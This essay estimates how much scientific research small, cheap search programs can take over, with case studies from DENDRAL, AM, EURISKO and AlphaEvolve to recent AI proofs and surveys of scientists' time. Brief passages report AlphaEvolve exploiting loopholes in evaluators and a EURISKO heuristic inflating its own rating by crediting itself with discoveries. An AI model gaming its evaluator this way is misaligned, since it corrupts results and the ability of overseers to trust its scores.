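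Bridewell and Langley used IPM to explain the water level in Ringkøbing Fjord in Denmark. They had about a year of hourly readings, along with data on the wind, the fresh water flowing in, the level of the open sea, and the number of open gates between the fjord and the sea. A library of only 16 processes allowed more than 65,000 model structures, which would have taken several days to evaluate. In this kind of work, some of the best-fitting models made no scientific sense but still scored higher than plausible ones.

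Bridewell and Langley had expected the processes to be enough, but found that they also had to write down constraints on how processes can fit together. Scientists use these constraints but rarely state them. Bridewell and Langley built them into a new version of the program.

A single constraint can make a search much smaller. Suppose the 16 processes consist of four groups of four alternatives, such as four possible formulas for the effect of the wind, and a sensible model uses exactly one from each group. This constraint cuts the number of possible combinations from 65,536 to 256. If the full search takes three days, the smaller one takes 17 minutes. An expert could state the constraint in a minute, but somebody first has to notice that the program lacks it.

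### Why specialized systems spread slowly

Set-up work explains much of why programs that cost almost nothing to run haven't taken over more of science. DENDRAL's developers spent thousands of hours putting chemical knowledge into a form the program could use. Chemists in the 1969 contest took 15 to 40 minutes per problem. If the set-up took 5,000 hours and each run saved a chemist half an hour, DENDRAL would have had to identify 10,000 molecules before it saved any time overall. Faster computers would have made little difference. New classes of molecules often needed new rules, which added to the set-up time.

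Building a program is more worthwhile when the same form of problem keeps recurring, because the initial work is spread over more uses. Each of Eve's drug tests took about a person-month and $15,000 to engineer, or about a dollar per compound for a library of 14,400. AlphaFold 2 took a large team years to build, and people have since used it for more than 200 million proteins. Symbolic regression has spread to many fields partly because they all keep measurements in tables, so astronomers and economists can use the same program, whereas neither could use DENDRAL's rules about ketones.

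Many research problems come up only once. If a biologist needs two months to set up a search that will answer one question, and could answer it by hand in one month, the program is a waste of time even if it runs in a second. Cheaper computing barely helps when set-up makes up most of the cost. If experts cost $50 an hour, 5,000 hours of set-up cost $250,000. If the computing costs another $1,000, making it free reduces the total by 0.4 per cent.

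The people who can do this work are also scarce. Valdes-Perez wrote that they need to know a science well enough to spot a task that nobody has automated, and also need to know algorithms, applied mathematics and statistics. They then had to get suitable data, which was often difficult.

The purpose of set-up work is to apply an old method to a new problem, and the people who did it didn't get much credit. According to Valdes-Perez, reviewers in AI often expected a new general method and marked down programs that applied an old one to a new scientific problem. He also thought that problems in one science often have close counterparts in another, so researchers could reuse more of each other's designs.

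### Can language models do the set-up work?

If language models can do the set-up, small programs would become worthwhile for many more problems. In the DENDRAL example, cutting set-up time from 5,000 hours to five would lower the break-even point from 10,000 molecules to ten.

There is some evidence that language models are reducing set-up work. When Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours. People mainly had to describe the problem and write an evaluator, and the language model wrote the search programs. In the Chalmers yeast system, too, GPT-4o mainly reduced set-up work.

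Language models can also translate mathematics from ordinary text into formal language. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from millions of problems that a language model had translated this way. Mistranslations did little harm, because the system could still practise on the resulting problems. AlphaProof helped the company reach a silver-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated those problems by hand, where a mistranslation could have lost points.

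Models have improved a lot since then, but people still check the formal statement when the answer matters. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude proved it in Lean. Aletheia correctly answered 50 questions that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, which shows how easily a system can misread a problem.

Models seem to be better at analysing data than at deciding what the results mean, as the reviews of Kosmos showed. A person still had to supply the data set and the goal. The reviews, from 2025, measured accuracy rather than hours saved, so they don't show how much less work set-up now takes.

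Someone has to check the evaluator before a long run. If the score rewards the wrong thing, a better search will only find wrong answers faster. AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in evaluators that people had written, and a model that writes its own evaluator can leave loopholes too. Reading a page of code usually takes less time than writing it, but the reader has to know what the code should measure.

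## Can a program form new concepts, theories and questions?

In nearly every case so far, people supplied the concepts and the goal, and a program searched for an answer in those terms. AM, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in 1975, instead made up mathematical concepts and chose which to develop further, without being given a problem to solve.

The program AM (Lenat, 1976) started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and deleting an element from a list. It stored each concept as a form with about 25 fields for its definition, examples, estimated worth and so on, most of them empty at first. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of equal sets, and always did the one with the best supporting reasons. It had 250 heuristics for carrying out tasks, suggesting new tasks and defining new concepts.

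### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat didn't give AM any numbers. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, describes how it got to them and then to primes. The main steps were:

1. AM tested random pairs of sets for equality, and hardly any were equal. One heuristic recommends loosening a definition that very few examples satisfy, so AM removed part of the test. One of the looser versions was true whenever two collections had the same length.
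2. Another heuristic looked for a standard form for collections of the same length. AM replaced every element with the symbol T, so that any collection of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these standard collections "numbers".
3. AM applied its set operations to the numbers. Combining two collections became addition, and AM arrived at multiplication in four different ways, including repeated addition.
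4. A heuristic suggests studying the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication is factoring, which led to the idea of a number's divisors.
5. Another heuristic suggests looking at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, one with a single divisor, 24 with two and 11 with three.

AM raised the rating of primes, the numbers with two divisors, because of a coincidence: every number it had found with three divisors was the square of a prime, as 49 is the square of 7.

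AM then conjectured that every number has exactly one factorization into primes, which is a basic theorem, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. It couldn't prove anything and relied on examples, so some of its conjectures were wrong. One was that if the product of two numbers is a square, both numbers are squares, but 2 × 8 = 16.

A run of AM took about an hour of processor time. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new concepts were very good, 100 were acceptable and 60 weren't worth the time AM spent on them. Mathematicians already knew nearly all the good ones.

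### Why did AM run dry?

AM's runs ended when the computer ran out of memory, but the quality of its work had already begun to fall. It never got far with remainders, or with the idea that one number can be greater than another. It constructed exponentiation as repeated multiplication, but found nothing special about it and moved on. In that case, the search reached a concept that any mathematician would want, but the evaluator failed to identify it as valuable.

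Lenat first blamed the heuristics. As AM's concepts moved further from sets, its fixed list of 250 heuristics became less useful, and it couldn't invent new ones for number theory. Lenat added a more awkward explanation in *EURISKO* (1983) and developed it with Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984).

AM stored each definition as a short program in Lisp, a programming language closely tied to mathematics, and made new concepts by altering these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produce sensible mathematics, but once the definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, similar changes seldom did. Lenat had therefore done an important part of the set-up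 work without noticing, by choosing a language in which useful concepts happen to be short.

Other researchers doubted that they could tell what AM had done. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) use it as an example of a wider fault in AI research, in which people build impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. Lenat's thesis gives some grounds for this criticism. He writes that AM received no help from its user during its best run, but according to the log of that run, the user had to give AM efficient methods for finding square roots, factors and divisors.

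The step to numbers is especially doubtful. Lenat considered it unfair to add a heuristic that could help in only one situation. But Haase, who partly rebuilt AM, points out in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the heuristic behind this step worked exactly once. It recognized only a few built-in ways of grouping collections, and it could do nothing more with the standard collections it produced. Lenat himself connected those rows of Ts with the general idea of number, by naming them.

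Haase concludes that a discovery program must be able to build new concepts from the ones it has already formed. But this makes the search grow very quickly. If a program combines 100 concepts in pairs, it gets 10,000 new ones. Combining those in pairs gives 100 million, and a third round gives 10^16. At 100 operations per concept, the third round takes 10^18 operations, which uses up the whole budget for cheap search, so the program needs a good way to discard concepts early.

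### Rules that rewrite rules

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts, so that it could alter them as AM had altered definitions. At first these alterations nearly always produced useless rules, because each heuristic contained large blocks of Lisp. Over six years Lenat divided the heuristics into many small labelled parts, and the average block shrank from 60 lines to three. The alterations then began to produce useful rules.

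EURISKO once took a heuristic that applied only when several conditions were all true and replaced the "and" between them with "or". It then considered the new version more often, but the heuristic was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote a rule against making that kind of change.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Most people entered about 20 large ships, but EURISKO entered 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and won the American national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Lenat had checked the results every morning and removed rules that looked wrong, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit.

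Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. In the game, damage to a ship's crew reduced the number of crew members to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. It also found loopholes in its own evaluator. One new heuristic got almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to protect part of the program from its own rules.

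EURISKO did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it examined 1,000 new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting. It also produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

The next table estimates the computation behind both programs, assuming a million operations a second.

| Work | Processor time | Operations | Time on a current workstation |
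|---|---|---|---|
| One run of AM | 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^9 | 0.004 seconds |
| All research on AM | 500 hours | 1.8 × 10^12 | 2 seconds |
| EURISKO, mathematics | 500 hours | 1.8 × 10^12 | 2 seconds |
| EURISKO, fleet design | 1,300 hours | 4.7 × 10^12 | 5 seconds |
| EURISKO, computer chips | About 10,000 hours | 3.6 × 10^13 | 36 seconds |

A workstation could now repeat all of this in less than a minute, but faster computers haven't turned AM's method into an automated mathematician. This suggests that a lack of computing power wasn't the main obstacle, though few people seem to have tested this. The computer scientist Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies that would have explained its successes and failures.

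### The easy and hard problems

Battleday and Gershman see a more basic difficulty. They divide science into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, somebody has already chosen the inputs, the outputs and a way to score answers, and has collected the data. The hard problem is getting to that point. Scientists have to decide which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it should satisfy, and they often learn while working on a problem that it was the wrong one.

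Finding the answer was an optimization problem for AlphaFold 2, but people chose the question. Biologists originally wanted to know how a protein chain moves as it folds. AlphaFold 2's developers instead asked only for the final shape, a question for which they had plenty of data.

Battleday and Gershman think the hard problem also arises outside scientific revolutions. Graduate students face it whenever they look for a topic, and usually need two to five years of training before they can find worthwhile problems they can solve.

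Their most detailed case is James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Michael Faraday had mapped the lines of force around magnets and electric circuits but couldn't explain them. In 1855 Maxwell took part of Faraday's data and described the lines using the mathematics of stresses in a continuous material. From 1861 he looked for a mechanism and imagined that the material was full of spinning vortices. This worked for magnetism, but neighbouring vortices would rub against each other. Engineers solve the same problem by putting idle wheels between gears, so Maxwell put small rolling particles between the vortices. The particles turned out to be a good model of electric current, and Maxwell extended the theory to electricity and then to light.

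Nobody has written a program that repeats this work. AI Feynman, the closest comparison that Battleday and Gershman examine, starts much later in the process. It recovered Newton's law of gravity from a table with columns for the force, two masses, six coordinates and the gravitational constant. Newton had to work out that no other quantities mattered and that the constant existed. Maxwell had to construct many of his quantities himself.

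### Is stating a problem a kind of search?

The Maxwell case shows that stating the problem was difficult, but not that it required anything other than search. Maxwell's moves look like search operators: borrowing a mechanism from another field, dropping an assumption, or adding a phenomenon. Some responded to a specific defect, such as the friction between vortices.

Schunn and Klahr saw students make smaller moves of the same kinds in the milk-truck experiment. The students changed how they described their data, and they also searched for experimental paradigms, which are types of experiment rather than single experiments. Students who had kept the house number constant later tried keeping the delivery item constant. Many also ran a route with two identical steps, found the result ambiguous, and rarely used such a route again.

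Choosing a paradigm first can make a search much smaller. If an experiment has ten settings with five values each, there are almost 10 million possible experiments. A paradigm that varies two settings and fixes the other eight leaves only 25. There are 45 ways to choose which two to vary.

A program could search for representations in a similar way if it could score them. If a workstation needed one second to find out whether a representation leads to a good theory, it could test a million representations within the limit for cheap search. That is enough to settle about 20 yes-or-no choices about how to describe a problem, and many ordinary research problems might need no more.

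But such a quick test rarely exists. Maxwell died in 1879, and the decisive evidence for his theory came in the late 1880s, when Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves. Maxwell relied on partial tests. Friction between vortices counted against one version of the model. In the early 1860s he calculated how fast waves would travel through his imaginary material, and the answer was within 2 per cent of the measured speed of light. AM's ratings were also partial tests, but much less reliable.

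So forming a theory looks to me like search in a very large space, with a slow final evaluator and unreliable early ones. Battleday and Gershman would probably consider this incomplete. They argue that a scientist's taste helps decide what the problem is, so there is nothing to evaluate until someone has exercised that taste. Their argument is strong when applied to choosing questions, but weaker when the question is already clear and the scientist only lacks the concepts to answer it.

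### Physical concepts from simulated experiments

*AI-Newton* (2025), by Yan-Qing Ma and colleagues at Peking University, describes a program that builds concepts to explain data. It received noisy measurements from 46 simulated experiments with objects such as balls and springs. It started without the concepts of velocity, mass or energy, but it could define velocity as the rate at which position changes, and mass by how far an object stretches a spring. It then used these concepts to look for laws.

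When a law held in some experiments and failed in others, AI-Newton tried adding terms to it. For example, a ball's energy of motion stays constant when it moves freely but changes when a spring pulls on it. Adding the energy stored in the spring makes the total constant again. The program found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws in this way, including Newton's second law and the conservation of energy.

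AI-Newton improved on AM in one respect, because it had a clear way to evaluate concepts, by whether they help to state laws that hold across many experiments. It also reused its concepts, as Haase recommended. But people had chosen 46 experiments that all obey Newtonian mechanics and had supplied operations such as calculating a rate of change. Galileo and Newton first had to work out that falling stones and planets should be studied together, and that colour and smell don't matter.

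A program can predict data well without forming such concepts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to find the formula behind its predictions. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the formula should have been Newton's law of gravity. Instead, the formula was wrong and varied between samples of solar systems.

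Ziming Liu and colleagues reported in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that a similar network did learn something like Newtonian forces when it was given only the most recent positions. A network given a long history can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse to the path, which is roughly what Kepler did. If it has only the last few positions, it has to calculate how the planet's motion is changing, which depends on the force.

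The two studies' results are more consistent than their conclusions suggest. A general learning method can form the right concept if the task rewards it, but here people who already knew which concept they wanted had to adjust the task.

### A new construction for an old conjecture

The best evidence that a program can create concepts nobody planned comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, along with a version in Lean.

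A unique game is a list of conditions on pairs of variables, in which the value of either variable in a pair determines the value of the other. An example is x − y = 3, where the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then wrap around to 0. If all the conditions can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because you can guess the value of one variable and work out the rest. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all the conditions can hold at once from games in which hardly any can.

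The result matters for many other problems, such as splitting the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An efficient method always gets at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

A proof like this needs a construction, a method for turning any case of a problem known to be hard into a unique game. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI proof uses a completely new construction. Nobody had given the model a list of constructions that included this one.

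Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024 that current algorithms couldn't do the conceptual revision that the hard problem requires. The proof is strong evidence that this is no longer true when the goal is clear and a program can check the final answer. It is only weak evidence about whether programs can choose goals, since Khot had stated the conjecture 24 years earlier and many people already knew it was important. Finding the proof also wasn't cheap search if we count the model's training.

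### Could a program have found general relativity?

According to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be impressive because the system couldn't have read the answer.

The cut-off date matters a great deal, though. By 1911 Einstein had already argued that the effects of gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region, and had predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had also developed most of the geometry he would need. A system with a 1911 cut-off would therefore start with much of the problem already stated. With a 1904 cut-off, it would also have to come up with special relativity and see that the existing theory of gravity doesn't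 fit it. Asking the system for a theory of gravity consistent with relativity would give it a further hint.

Researchers have begun to train language models on old texts. Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues in Zurich made a family of models called Ranke-4B, the earliest of which has a training-data cut-off of 1913. Each has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens. Training one took about 2 × 10^21 operations, or 2,000 times the limit for cheap search.

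These models are meant for studying how people in the past thought, and they are far too small for a fair version of Hassabis's test. A much stronger one would be hard to make, because current models learn from trillions of tokens and there is so little text from before 1911. A model might therefore fail only because it had too little training text. Developers also have to keep out later material, such as a modern introduction to an old physics book.

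### Can a program choose the question?

Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, give several reasons why choosing a research question is hard to automate. The information that researchers use to choose is scattered and often subjective, and includes colleagues' opinions, news articles and funding announcements. It is also difficult to score whether something is worth knowing. They add that people may want to stay involved even if a program could choose the questions, since the choice depends on what society needs.

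*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes one of the few attempts to test this. A language model extracted 353 claims from 100 pre-2021 papers on the atmospheres of planets around other stars, and a program found 161 pairs of claims that might conflict. A person reviewed 16 of the highest-ranked pairs, and only one was a real contradiction, in which two groups had measured the wind speed on the same planet as about 8 and 1.7 kilometres a second.

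The system turned this conflict and some weaker signals into 11 questions, which a person edited down to ten. It ranked them with a human-written formula. Significance counted for 35 per cent of the score, the strength of the conflict counted for 25 per cent, and feasibility, novelty and how much an answer would teach made up the rest. Mao then compared the questions with 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026.

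| What later papers did | Questions |
|---|---|
| Answered the question | 2 |
| Partly addressed it | 7 |
| Raised it but left it open | 1 |
| Ignored it | 0 |

One of the answered questions was whether a surprisingly low measurement of water on the planet HD 209458 b was real. Later analyses found a normal amount, so the system had picked out a published result that was probably wrong.

The overall score is less impressive because Mao didn't compare the system's questions with any others. Astronomers study these planets intensively, and the James Webb Space Telescope began sending data in 2022, so later papers might have at least partly addressed almost any sensible question about them. Some knowledge from after the cut-off also seems to have got into the questions. One question is whether the telescope's observations have confirmed predictions made before its launch, but it launched in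 December 2021, a year after the cut-off. Mao mentions that an editor reworded one question for the test.

A better test would mix the program's questions with questions that experts chose before the cut-off and questions drawn at random from the same papers. Judges who didn't know where each question came from could then assess how much researchers had learned by pursuing it. This test would still favour fashionable questions over good ones that everybody ignored.

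## What share of research is cheap search?

Small programs have done some of the work in almost every part of research. The next table lists the best such example for each part from the earlier sections and adds a row for proofs.

| Part of research | Best cheap system | Operations | Who did the set-up work | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | None outside AM's own mathematics | – | – | Nearly everything |
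| Forming categories | Programs that group stars by infrared spectra | No figure | Astronomers who supplied the spectra | Deciding what the groups mean |
| Finding laws | BACON, AI Feynman, Eureqa | 10^5 to 4 × 10^16 | People who picked the variables and collected the data | Deciding what to measure and what a formula means |
| Inferring hidden structures | DENDRAL | 3 × 10^8 | Chemists and programmers, over thousands of hours | Purifying the compound and choosing between the last candidates |
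| Building process models | IPM | 3 × 10^15 | Bridewell and Langley, who wrote the processes and constraints | Noticing what the library lacked |
| Choosing experiments | Adam | 10^10 | King's group, which modelled the yeast and specified the robot | Growing the yeast |
| Interpreting results | Adam | 10^10 | King's group | Thinking of explanations outside the model |
| Proving theorems | Prover9 and searches of small tables | 5 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^15 | Mathematicians who chose the laws | About two dozen very hard cases |
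| Revising concepts | AM | 4 × 10^9 | Lenat, who wrote 115 concepts and 250 heuristics | Recognizing which new concepts matter |

Two of these figures are new. The IPM figure assumes three days of computing at 10^10 operations a second, and the figure for Adam's interpretation assumes 1,000 operations for each of its 6.7 million measurements.

Eight of the nine parts have a cheap system, but this doesn't mean that 89 per cent of research is cheap search. Each system did only a narrow piece of its part, and only after people had set it up. The table also leaves out reading, writing, handling samples and applying for grants, which take up much of a scientist's week.

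### Questions, hours or money?

The share depends heavily on whether we count questions or calendar time. Cheap search settled nearly all the questions in the Equational Theories Project. Only 16 implications in a million were still open after the first weeks, but most of the project's calendar time came after that point.

Measuring by hours is also ambiguous, because programs can do work that nobody would have done by hand. If a mathematician needed ten minutes per implication, all 22 million would take 3.7 million hours, or about 1,800 years of full-time work, but the programs didn't take that work away from anyone. For a forecast, the useful figure is the share of people's current working hours that a program could take over.

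A third way to measure the share is by spending. Computing for AlphaFold 2 cost far less than measuring the protein structures it was trained on, and computing for the AI Scientist's papers cost far less than the human work on them. Cheap search therefore saves money mainly by replacing paid work or making experiments unnecessary.

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory spends $1 million a year: $600,000 on pay, $350,000 on equipment and materials, and $50,000 on computing. If cheap search takes over 5 per cent of the paid hours, it saves $30,000, or 3 per cent of the budget. If $100,000 of the budget goes on experiments where better choices make half the runs unnecessary, the laboratory saves another $50,000. The total saving is then 8 per cent, most of it from materials. A theory group that spends 90 per cent of its budget on pay would save 4.5 per cent, all of it from people's time.

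None of these measures includes waiting time. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Scientists do other work in the meantime, so these delays hardly appear in a count of hours, though they can determine when a project finishes.

### How do scientists spend their time?

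Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* reports a survey of 347 readers of *The Scientist*. They worked 52 hours a week on average and spent more than half of that on experiments, writing and reading. Grant applications and administration took about 5 per cent. Compared with five years earlier, 37 per cent spent more time planning experiments and 55 per cent spent less time doing them, perhaps because they had become senior enough to have students.

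The most detailed recent figures come from SciNet, a database of research tasks. Language models wrote its descriptions of what researchers in each field regularly do (Althoff, *SciNet*). A release from March 2026 contains 26,371 of these descriptions. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, used another version with 7,262 tasks. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives SciNet's estimates of how researchers divide their time. The last column of the next table converts these estimates to a 40-hour week.

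| Activity | Share of research time | Share of all working time | Hours in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 10.5% | 4.2 |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 10.1% | 4.0 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 5.9% | 2.3 |
| All other research, such as forming hypotheses | 27.8% | 10.2% | 4.1 |
| Teaching, peer review and other non-research work | – | 63.4% | 25.4 |

These figures are estimates from a database that a language model built, not time diaries, and they average over very different jobs, from mathematicians to doctors who see patients most of the day. Readers of The Scientist reported spending far more time on research, including over 26 hours a week on experiments, writing and reading alone. The split within research time seems more believable to me than the figure of 63.4 per cent for everything else.

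People's time may also go to different tasks once they have AI agents. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) breaks down the roughly 80 hours that a researcher spent on a project in which agents wrote and evaluated multiple-choice questions. Building and running the pipeline took 42 hours, getting and formatting the data took 10, defining the problem took 8, and designing the evaluation and interpreting the results took the other 20. The agents wrote all the questions, while the researcher spent most of the time on set-up. This was a single project, so the proportions may not be typical.

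### How much of science can AI help with?

In *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, Gao and Wang (2023) tried to measure AI's direct use and potential benefit across all of science, using 87.6 million publications from 1960 to 2019. To measure direct use, they took two- and three-word phrases common in the titles of AI papers, such as "neural network", and counted them in publications from other fields. To estimate potential benefit, they extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "predict" and "property", from the titles of AI papers and patents. A field scores highly if its own titles often contain the same pairs.

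Direct use rose sharply after 2015, and by 2019 "neural network" was the tenth most common phrase in the titles of physics papers. Direct use differed a lot between disciplines, but the potential benefit differed much less. Almost every discipline had some subfields with high scores. For instance, radiology and nuclear medicine scored highly, although medicine as a whole didn't rank near the top.

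These scores can rank fields, but they don't measure what share of the work AI could do. A chemist might spend a year making compounds and an afternoon predicting their properties, then publish a paper with "predicting properties" in the title. The paper's score would reflect only the afternoon's work. The data also end before large language models became useful, although this makes them somewhat more relevant to specialized systems.

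Economists have instead divided research into stages. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use four: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. They multiply the productivity of the stages to get the productivity of science as a whole:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is for questions, β for ideas, γ for designs and δ for testing. If a program doubles γ and nothing else changes, ω doubles too.

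The formula makes sense if a program improves the quality of the designs. Suppose one in ten candidate drugs passes a test, and a program raises this to two in ten. The laboratory then finds twice as many drugs with the same number of tests, even if it saves no time. A share of hours therefore understates the value of cheap search when the search finds better candidates than people would. But if the program only makes design faster, the formula overstates the benefit. If design takes ten hours of a 100-hour project, doing it twice as fast saves five hours.

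Agrawal and colleagues think AI has helped most with design so far, through tools such as AlphaFold, and less with choosing questions. They expect bigger gains in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, which has few unexplained observations. They assume, as a premise of their model, that good judgment will stay hard for AI for roughly the next ten years. The proofs of autumn 2026 should make us less confident in predictions of that kind.

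### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of specialized AI models, and a survey. The survey covered 637 researchers in the US and UK, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). The researchers said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. They used specialized models about as much as they used coding assistants. They mostly used language models for coding and writing, and specialized models for prediction and simulation.

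Nearly half of the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble. AI can cause a backlog if it speeds up generating hypotheses more than testing them. Suppose a laboratory generates ten hypotheses a week and tests all ten. If AI helps it generate 40 per cent more but test only 10 per cent more, it will generate 14 a week and test 11, so the backlog will grow by three a week, or about 150 a year.

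The seven-hour figure may also be too high, because people can save time on one task and lose it on another. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) distinguishes time that a clock records from time saved over the whole workflow, up to the point where somebody uses the output. If AI saves a scientist an hour on an analysis, and a colleague later spends 40 minutes finding a mistake in it, the net saving is 20 minutes. Scientists in the survey reported spending substantial time checking AI's output.

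Anthropic's study suggests that people don't yet use AI for each task in proportion to the time it takes. According to PyTorchKR, gathering data takes 28.6 per cent of research time but makes up only 11.5 per cent of sessions with Claude, while writing takes 16 per cent of the time and makes up 32 per cent of sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing make up more than half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Session and message counts don't measure how many hours AI saved, but much of this help clearly has little to do with search.

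The study also estimates how much AI could do if researchers used it fully. According to a Chinese report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), the estimate is 27 to 52 per cent of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38 per cent. The report's headline presents this as a three-day working week. But if research takes only 14.6 hours of a 40-hour week, as SciNet estimates, 38 per cent of that is about 5.5 hours, or less than one working day.

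That is also less than the seven hours that scientists say they already save. Perhaps AI saves them time on teaching and administration too, or they overestimate the savings, or SciNet underestimates how much research they do.

### Work that stops counting as research

Biologists compare the sequences of two proteins to find out whether the proteins are related. Two chains of 300 amino acids can line up in more than 10^170 ways, because a gap can go almost anywhere in either chain. In 1970 Saul Needleman and Christian Wunsch published a method that finds the best alignment without trying them all. The method finds the best way to align the first i amino acids of one chain with the first j of the other, for every i and j. Each of these alignments depends on three shorter ones, since the last step either pairs two amino acids or leaves a gap in one chain. The program fills in a table with 300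 × 300, or 90,000, entries. This takes about 2.5 million operations, the figure used earlier for Adam.

Sequence alignment is a nearly perfect example of cheap search, but few biologists would now count running an alignment as research. The same has happened to much of statistics. People stop counting a task as research once programs can do it this easily, so the share of research that programs do seems to stay low however much they take over.

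The next table shows how large this effect could be for one imaginary study in biology. All the hours are made up.

| Task | Hours in 1970 | Hours today |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells and measuring them | 500 | 550 |
| Comparing sequences | 150 | 5 |
| Calculating statistics | 100 | 5 |
| Preparing data and writing scripts | 0 | 200 |
| Choosing the question, interpreting and writing | 250 | 240 |
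| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Programs now do 240 of the 1,000 hours of work on the 1970 list, or 24 per cent, all of it in two tasks. Those two tasks take ten hours on today's list, so automating them completely would save 1 per cent. If a small specialized program could also do 40 of the 200 hours of data preparation, cheap search could do 50 hours, or 5 per cent, of today's work.

Both figures are correct, but they lead to different forecasts. AI will do half of the research on the 1970 list once it takes over another 260 hours, but on today's list it has to take over 500. Anyone forecasting that AI will do most research should therefore specify which year's tasks they mean. Today's list is better for predicting what will happen to scientists' jobs, while a fixed old list is better for measuring how far automation has come.

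The imaginary study still takes 1,000 hours because people found new things to do with the time. Something similar seems to have happened in real research. *Labor Out of Place* notes that computers haven't reduced the hours that scientific work takes, and that scientists now do the typing and calculation that specialized technicians did in the mid-twentieth century.

The list of research questions can also shift towards ones that suit AI. Codreanu and colleagues found a tilt towards safer questions among the scientists they surveyed. If scientists increasingly pick questions that suit their programs, those programs will do a larger share of research even if they don't improve.

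### An estimate in hours

This reference's own estimate is that cheap search could take over about 5 per cent of the hours that people now spend on research, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 per cent. It rests on these assumptions:

1. Research time divides as SciNet estimates, on average across all fields. Teaching, peer review and other non-research work don't count.
2. Each program stays within 10^18 operations, including any training, and no large model helps to set it up.
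3. Work that software already does doesn't count, so this is a share of today's list.
4. Programs don't handle samples. They reduce the time spent gathering data only by making some experiments unnecessary.
5. People spend part of the time they save on setting up the programs and checking the results.

The next table shows how much of each activity cheap search could take over in a low, a middle and a high case. These percentages are estimates based on judgment.

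| Activity | Share of research time | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 2% | 8% | 20% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All other research | 27.8% | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Total before set-up and checking | 100% | 2.5% | 7.8% | 19.6% |
| Part of the saving lost to set-up and checking | – | One half | One third | One quarter |
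| Total after set-up and checking | – | 1.3% | 5.2% | 14.7% |

For data gathering, the middle case assumes that an eighth of the time goes to repeated experiments within a fixed range, and that choosing experiments better would make two-thirds of them unnecessary. The Robot Scientist also saved about two-thirds compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment, though that saving was in money.

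The 15 per cent for analysing data covers time that people spend trying formulas, models and settings by hand. The 5 per cent for other research covers tasks such as listing candidate explanations and looking for links between papers. The figure for writing is zero because no program that uses little compute can score a paper well enough to guide a search.

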